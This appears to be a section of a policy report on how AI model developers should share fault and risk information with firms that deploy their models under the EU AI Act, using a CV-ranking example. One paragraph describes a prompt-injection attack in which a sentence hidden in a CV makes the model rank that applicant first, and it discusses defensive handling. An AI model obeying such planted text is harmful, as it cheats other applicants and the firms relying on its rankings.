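Before choosing a model, the recruitment firm tells two developers in writing that it will rank job applicants, and asks whether they have tested for penalties on career breaks. One replies that it has not. The other reports a small penalty in English CVs and no tests in other languages. The firm chooses the second developer's model and still runs its own 200 pairs, because most of its applicants write in Dutch. It finds a penalty of eleven places, replaces dates with durations, and warns employers about the remaining penalty.

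The firm sends the pairs to the developer, which reproduces the result and warns its other customers. Four months later the developer announces a new version. The firm runs its 610 labelled CVs and its 200 pairs through both versions and finds that the penalty has almost gone, but that the new version misreads vocational qualifications more often. It adds a list of Dutch diplomas to its instructions to the model and tests again. It then uses the new version for new vacancies and keeps the old version for those already open.

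If the developer is less helpful, the firm's question about career breaks gets no reply, but the firm can still test, filter and warn. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues covers what information about the rented model a firm has used in managing risk, and how it documents the uncertainties. The unanswered question, with its date, belongs in that documentation. This record could help to reduce a fine if it turned out that only the developer knew about the fault.

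### Trade secrets and security

Under the AI Act's recitals, suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, and Schnurr notes that developers may regard even performance figures as commercially sensitive. One answer may be to follow the FDA, whose letters can tell every manufacturer about a risk while withholding one company's confidential evidence for it. A developer could similarly disclose that a version ranks people with career gaps lower while revealing very little about how it trained the model.

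A confidentiality agreement can cover the test data, the exact scores and the method, but not the fault itself, because Article 13 obliges the firm to describe foreseeable risks in instructions that employers will read. Although showing the evidence only to a regulator does not help the firm write a warning, it works for facts that the firm relies on but does not need to know in detail, such as whether the developer checked its training data for tampering.

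Information about attacks needs more care. If a sentence hidden in a CV makes the model rank that applicant first, a warning that quotes the sentence to hundreds of customers will soon reach other applicants. The developer could send customers a filter that blocks the trick and publish the details after correcting the model. The AI risk-management guide suggests reporting critical vulnerabilities to regulators or to information-sharing organisations, through which companies exchange security warnings.

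### Cost and fear of lawsuits

Answering customers individually takes a lot of staff time. If 10,000 business customers each asked one question that took two hours to answer, the developer would need about twelve people working full-time for a year. Schnurr worries that a large number of vague requests would also delay the legitimate ones. Most firms would ask similar questions, so a developer could publish answers to the common ones and keep its staff for the rest. Change notices and fault warnings take almost no work per customer.

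The dispute over drug labels suggests that companies fear lawsuits rather than paperwork. The FDA estimated that its 2013 proposal on label changes would cost society between $4,237 and $25,852 a year. Taylor (2015), a lawyer writing for an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, cited an estimate of more than $4 billion a year. The FDA counted the cost of filing and reviewing label changes, while most of the critics' economic concerns were about lawsuits.

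A model developer has the same worry. Confirming that its model marks down applicants for career gaps would create proof that it knew. Where liability depends on knowledge, it might prefer not to investigate, just as a deploying firm would turn down a free test if the law excused unknown faults. Courts and regulators could make ignoring a report riskier than answering it by treating a timely warning as evidence of care and an ignored report as evidence against the developer.

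### Suppliers that forbid high-risk use

Article 25(2) has an exception for providers that clearly rule out high-risk use, but Article 25(4), which covers the recruitment firm's agreement with its supplier, does not. Schnurr would in effect add one, so that a developer whose terms clearly forbid high-risk use would owe nothing. The exception would not protect a developer that marketed its model to recruiters, or that knew of the use and accepted it.

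There is a fair argument for letting developers exclude some uses. A company that sells a model for writing emails shouldn't have to support medical devices it never agreed to supply, and without a way out it might stop selling to small firms altogether. But developers could then all adopt the same exclusion clause. If it covered recruitment, some recruitment firms would leave the market or run open-weight models. Others would ignore the clause and keep quiet, so they would be the last to hear of a fault.

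A narrower exception would avoid most of that harm. A developer that bans recruitment uses could be excused from answering questions about recruitment, but it would still have to send its general warnings and change notices, which go to every customer anyway. If it learned of a customer's ranker, it would have to close the account or accept the full duty.

### Faults nobody knows about

Information-sharing rules can only help firms learn what somebody already knows. A model may have a bias triggered by a style of writing for years before anyone tests for it, and a deadline for warnings would not help the applicants during that time.

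Pooled reports can shorten that time for rare faults. If a model garbles one CV in 10,000, a firm that ranks 50,000 a year will have about five such cases. If someone notices one case in twenty, the firm will see one every four years and probably blame the applicant's file. Across 400 products with that volume, customers would notice about 100 cases a year, and a developer that collected them would soon see the pattern.

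A developer's reports are less useful when every company's model has the same bias, as with the preference for elite universities in Facchini's experiment. Switching suppliers would not remove the bias, and no single developer would know that other models shared it. Schnurr suggests an industry database of AI incidents, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity, with standard report forms and protection for trade secrets. Existing AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports from users. Rejected applicants don't know how a hiring tool scored anyone else, so many of the reports on these tools would have to come from firms that test them.
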